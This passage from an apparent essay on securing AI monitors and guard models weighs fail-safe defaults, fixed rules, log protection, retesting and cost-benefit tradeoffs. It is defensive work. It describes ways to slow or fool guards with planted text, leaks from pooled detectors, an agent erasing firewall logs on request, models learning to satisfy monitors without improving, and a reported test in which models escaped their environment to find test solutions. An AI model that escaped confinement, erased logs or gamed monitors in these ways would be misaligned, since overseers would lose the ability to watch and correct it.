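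Using a more capable guard model is not a reliable alternative. *From Shield to Target* argues that more capable models are easier to slow because they follow the planted structure more faithfully, but its results are mixed. On the shopping site, the same text slowed GPT-4o-mini by a factor of 27.6 but DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, by a factor of only 6.9.

A time limit also forces a choice between failing open and failing closed, and the shopping-site experiment showed that either can go badly. The safe choice depends on which harm is worse. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* illustrates fail-safe defaults with a shop's emergency exit, which keeps outsiders out but lets people inside escape. For an agent, let *q* be the probability that an action is harmful when no verdict has arrived, *H* the harm it would do that nobody could undo, and *D* the cost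 of stopping. The system should stop if

*q* × *H* > *D*

The table applies this rule to the T-shirt assistant, using invented costs in dollars.

| Action | *H* | *D* | *q* × *H* if 1 in 1,000 is harmful | *q* × *H* if 1 in 2 is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add to cart | 1 | 2 | 0.001 | 0.50 |
| Pay | 200 | 2 | 0.20 | 100 |

A developer who estimated *q* from ordinary traffic would let both actions through. But an attacker chooses which checks time out, so a missing verdict is a sign of a possible attack and should raise *q*. With the higher *q*, the system should still add the shirt to the cart but hold the payment.

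Judging what is reversible can be difficult. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant that, while booking gym classes, removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo it. Its user might have assumed that anyone can cancel a booking. Developers therefore need to consider in advance everyone an action affects. The agencies' guidance recommends classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and having designers or operators, never the agent, decide which ones need human approval.

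### Use fixed rules for what nobody can undo

A second model is a poor backup for the first when an action is irreversible, because both may miss the same attacks. In Yang's tests, fixed rules complemented a guard model much better than a second guard model did. The agencies recommend approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes, and by a person as well when the stakes are high. Yang's result suggests that a vote among similar models adds less safety than one would expect from the number of votes.

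A fixed rule might let an assistant pay only a shop the user has named, or send an address only to that shop. Persuasive text can't change such a rule, because the software enforcing it doesn't interpret language. Ge uses this argument to support isolating agents through the operating system, and built a prototype that combines isolation with a model judge, short-lived permissions for each agent and a log. A typical check took about 980 milliseconds, and the judge accounted for all but 18 of them.

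This is good evidence that fixed controls are fast, but weaker evidence that they are effective. The prototype used lighter isolation than Ge recommends for real use, and the test of the full system covered only 100 cases and included no attacker who adapted to the defences.

The main drawback of fixed rules is that they need maintenance. Yang's rules, for example, did badly on cloud services because they weren't written to cover them. Those rules listed forbidden patterns. A list of permitted actions would have blocked the unfamiliar actions, but also many harmless ones that nobody had thought to include.

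### Share little between users and reveal little to them

Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, least common mechanism, addresses the leaks from pooled detectors. The principle is to minimise the mechanisms that users share. For a monitor, this means keeping a separate memory for each user and deleting it when it is no longer useful.

The monitor should also reply only "allow" or "block", with no score, the same wording each time and, where possible, the same delay. If a guard takes between 50 and 400 milliseconds, the system can always answer after 400. Most users then wait slightly longer than necessary, but the timing reveals nothing about the check. There is some evidence for both measures. Hughes and colleagues' attack on guards' training data required the guard's probabilities, and delaying answers stopped the timing attack on multi-exit networks.

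Logs need protection from the agent as well as from thieves. In the agencies' example, an insider asks a software-update agent to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent does so because its permissions allow it. Ge found that OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, keeps its log in a folder where a compromised agent could overwrite it. The agencies advise giving agents no write access to logs and holding any request to delete records until a person reviews it.

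A monitor shouldn't depend on software that the agent can reach, because sometimes the agent is the attacker. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) describes an OpenAI test in which models escaped their test environment, partly by exploiting an unknown flaw in other software, and accessed the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face to find the test's solutions. OpenAI had turned off its usual safeguards for the test, so the incident doesn't show whether a monitor would have stopped the models.

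A log that nobody can delete creates a privacy problem. One solution is to keep a permanent record of only the time, the type of action and the verdict, and to store the conversation separately for a limited period.

### Recheck after every update

Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation requires a system to check every access, and they were wary of saving time by reusing the result of an earlier check. The agencies describe a customer-support agent that keeps relying on old permissions after an attacker has taken over one of its components. A probe's threshold can become outdated in the same way, because developers set it for a model that may since have changed.

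After each update, developers should therefore reset the threshold using stored harmless prompts and rerun a set of known harmful ones. Both steps worked well in Shire and Kim's experiments. Outsiders must not be able to see or change either set. The harmful set also has to be fairly large. If a probe's detection rate falls from 40 to 20 percent, it would catch two of ten harmful prompts instead of four, which is easy to dismiss as chance. The same fall is easier to distinguish from chance with 100 prompts, where the probe would catch 20 instead of 40.

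### Keep its verdicts out of training

A model can learn to satisfy a monitor without improving its behaviour, as Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning showed. Developers should therefore avoid using a monitor's verdicts as a training reward, even though this means giving up any improvement the reward might have brought.

Developers will probably still use the monitor to choose between finished versions of a model. This also favours models that satisfy the monitor, but far more weakly than training does. Choosing the best of eight versions provides at most three bits of information, whereas training can use millions of the monitor's outputs. A cautious developer could keep a second monitor that is used for neither training nor selection, but would then have to build and maintain both.

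### Test what attackers can make it do

Tests of monitors usually measure how many attacks a monitor misses and how often it flags ordinary traffic. Developers also need to know how often it flags harmless work when someone is trying to trigger false alarms. In Xiao's experiment, extra caution harmed Gemini only when someone planted a false warning.

Measures of delay can mislead in the same way. Vendrell Farreny, Jordà Roca and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Generative Application Firewall (GAF)*, propose a single gateway that enforces security rules for all of an organisation's AI applications. They measure the delay it adds as

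Δ = p95(time with the gateway) − p95(time without it)

where p95 is the time within which 95 percent of requests finish. This is a sensible measure of ordinary service. But an attacker who delayed 4 percent of requests by ten minutes might hardly change it. The measure also stops when the model begins its reply, so it leaves out checks on later actions. A test for attacks should report the longest delays and the number of checks that time out.

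The cost of all this is paying skilled people to attack the monitor, and they have to repeat the work as attackers adapt.

### Where the principles conflict

**Pooling and privacy.** The firewall tracks users, sessions and conversations over time, so it could catch an attack spread over many accounts. To do so it must pool data across users, and pooled data can leak. One compromise is to base live verdicts on a single user's history and pool the data only for a later review. A query then reveals nothing about other people's queries, although a coordinated attack may succeed before the review finds it. Suspending an account after the review may still reveal something, but much more slowly, and the attacker loses the account.

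**Secrecy and redress.** A monitor that hides its decisions gives attackers less to learn from, but people who don't know that it blocked or weakened their answer can't appeal. Vendrell Farreny and colleagues recommend documenting how cut-offs appear and when to try again, which helps both honest programmers and attackers. A service could tell users that it blocked a request and give them a way to reach a human reviewer, without revealing a score or the exact rule. Someone who loses an account deserves a fuller explanation than someone who loses one reply, because the harm is greater.

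**Openness and secrecy.** Saltzer and Schroeder argued that a mechanism's design should be public, so that many people can examine it, and that security should depend on keys that are easier to protect. They acknowledged that some experts prefer a secret design because it makes break-ins harder. Keeping a guard model's weights secret does help, at least against altered photos like those of Shi and colleagues. But a guard model takes far longer to replace than a password. A sensible division is to publish the monitor's general design and policy, and keep its weights and test cases secret.

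### What official guidance covers

Official guidance offers more on securing agents than on securing the monitors that watch them. In separate guidance on using AI for cyber security, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) gives the clearest warning about the defences themselves: poorly designed systems can "introduce new attack paths" through excessive access, reliance on untrusted inputs, or automated actions without adequate safeguards. All three risks apply directly to monitors.

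The joint guidance from the six agencies is less consistent. It warns that every component widens the attack surface, then recommends adding several, including a second agent to check tasks against policy and multiple independent monitoring systems. This can be good advice if the additions stop enough attacks, but the agencies don't explain how to secure the second agent. They recommend regularly testing whether an agent can bypass its guardrails and monitors, but not whether an outsider can make those safeguards block harmless work. They also recommend that an agent stop and ask a person whenever a situation is uncertain, which would let an attacker interrupt the agent by creating uncertainty.

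OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, has a principle of "least agency". According to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, this means giving agents only the autonomy they need for safe, limited tasks. The principle supports limiting a monitor to blocking.

The US standards agency NIST has two relevant unfinished projects. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* will adapt NIST's catalogue of security controls to AI, which US agencies now call "Super Intelligence". As part of this project, NIST plans guidance for both single agents and groups of agents, but by October 2026 it had released only a concept paper and an outline for predictive AI.

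The other project is a profile that applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to AI. NIST divided the draft into securing AI systems, using AI for defence and countering attacks that use AI. A monitor falls under the first two, since it is used for defence and must itself be secured. NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* lists the draft as still under review after public comment. Nextgov's *NIST releases finalized guidelines on protecting AI from attacks* (2025) reports that NIST's finished guide to attacks on machine learning also warns that defences are still developing.

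### The shopping assistant redesigned

Suppose a developer rebuilds the T-shirt assistant on these principles. Fixed rules let it read the shop's pages, add items to the cart, and pay that shop up to a limit the user sets, with delivery to a saved address. They forbid everything else. The guard receives the user's request and a few fields describing the proposed action, and has half a second to veto it. If the guard gives no verdict, the assistant may still add a shirt to the cart, but a payment waits for the user's approval. After three vetoes, the assistant asks the user what to do.

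The table shows what someone could still achieve by planting text in a customer review.

| Attacker's aim | What the system does | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Send the user's address to another site | A fixed rule refuses, whatever the guard's verdict | The shop itself may misuse the address |
| Buy the wrong shirt | The guard compares the item with the request | The wrong shirt may have a convincing name |
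| Slow the guard | The review never reaches it, and its time is limited | The planner may still be slow |
| Trigger vetoes | The user takes over after three | The user loses time and may approve carelessly |
| Learn about other shoppers | The guard has no shared memory | Other parts of the shop may leak |

The fixed rules prevent the worst outcome even if the guard fails completely. The guard is most useful for mistakes that a rule can't describe, such as choosing a blue shirt when the user wanted green. Most of the remaining problems are easy to fix or would exist without a guard.

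### Deciding whether a monitor is worth adding

Following every principle still leaves some risk, so a developer has to compare it with the benefit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that harmful outputs cost $100,000 a year without a monitor and $10,000 with one, and that the monitor's accidental blocks cost $5,000. The monitor pays for itself as long as the other harms it makes possible, such as deliberate outages and leaks, cost less than

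100,000 − 10,000 − 5,000 = $85,000 a year

Any running costs come out of the same amount. The table shows how the limit changes with different assumptions, also invented.

| Situation | Harm without monitor | Harm with monitor | Accidental blocks | Limit on other harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First estimate | $100,000 | $10,000 | $5,000 | $85,000 |
| Attackers adapt to the monitor | $100,000 | $60,000 | $5,000 | $35,000 |
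| Fixed rules are already in place | $30,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 | $20,000 |

Suppose the developer expects one deliberate outage a year, costing $20,000, and a 2 percent annual chance of a $1 million leak, which also averages $20,000 a year. The total of $40,000 is well within the first limit but above the other two. The monitor seems worth its cost only if attackers don't adapt and the company has no simpler protection. In the last row, the rules already prevent most of the harm, so the monitor prevents little more, even though it stops most of what remains.

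The result also depends on whose losses the company counts. Users suffer much of the harm from wrongful blocks and leaks, while the company may gain most from preventing a scandal. A monitor can therefore profit the company but leave its users worse off.

A developer can measure accidental blocks with little risk by running the monitor for a few weeks with blocking turned off and counting what it would have stopped. This trial won't show how often attackers would trigger the monitor on purpose, because they gain nothing from triggering one that can't block anything.
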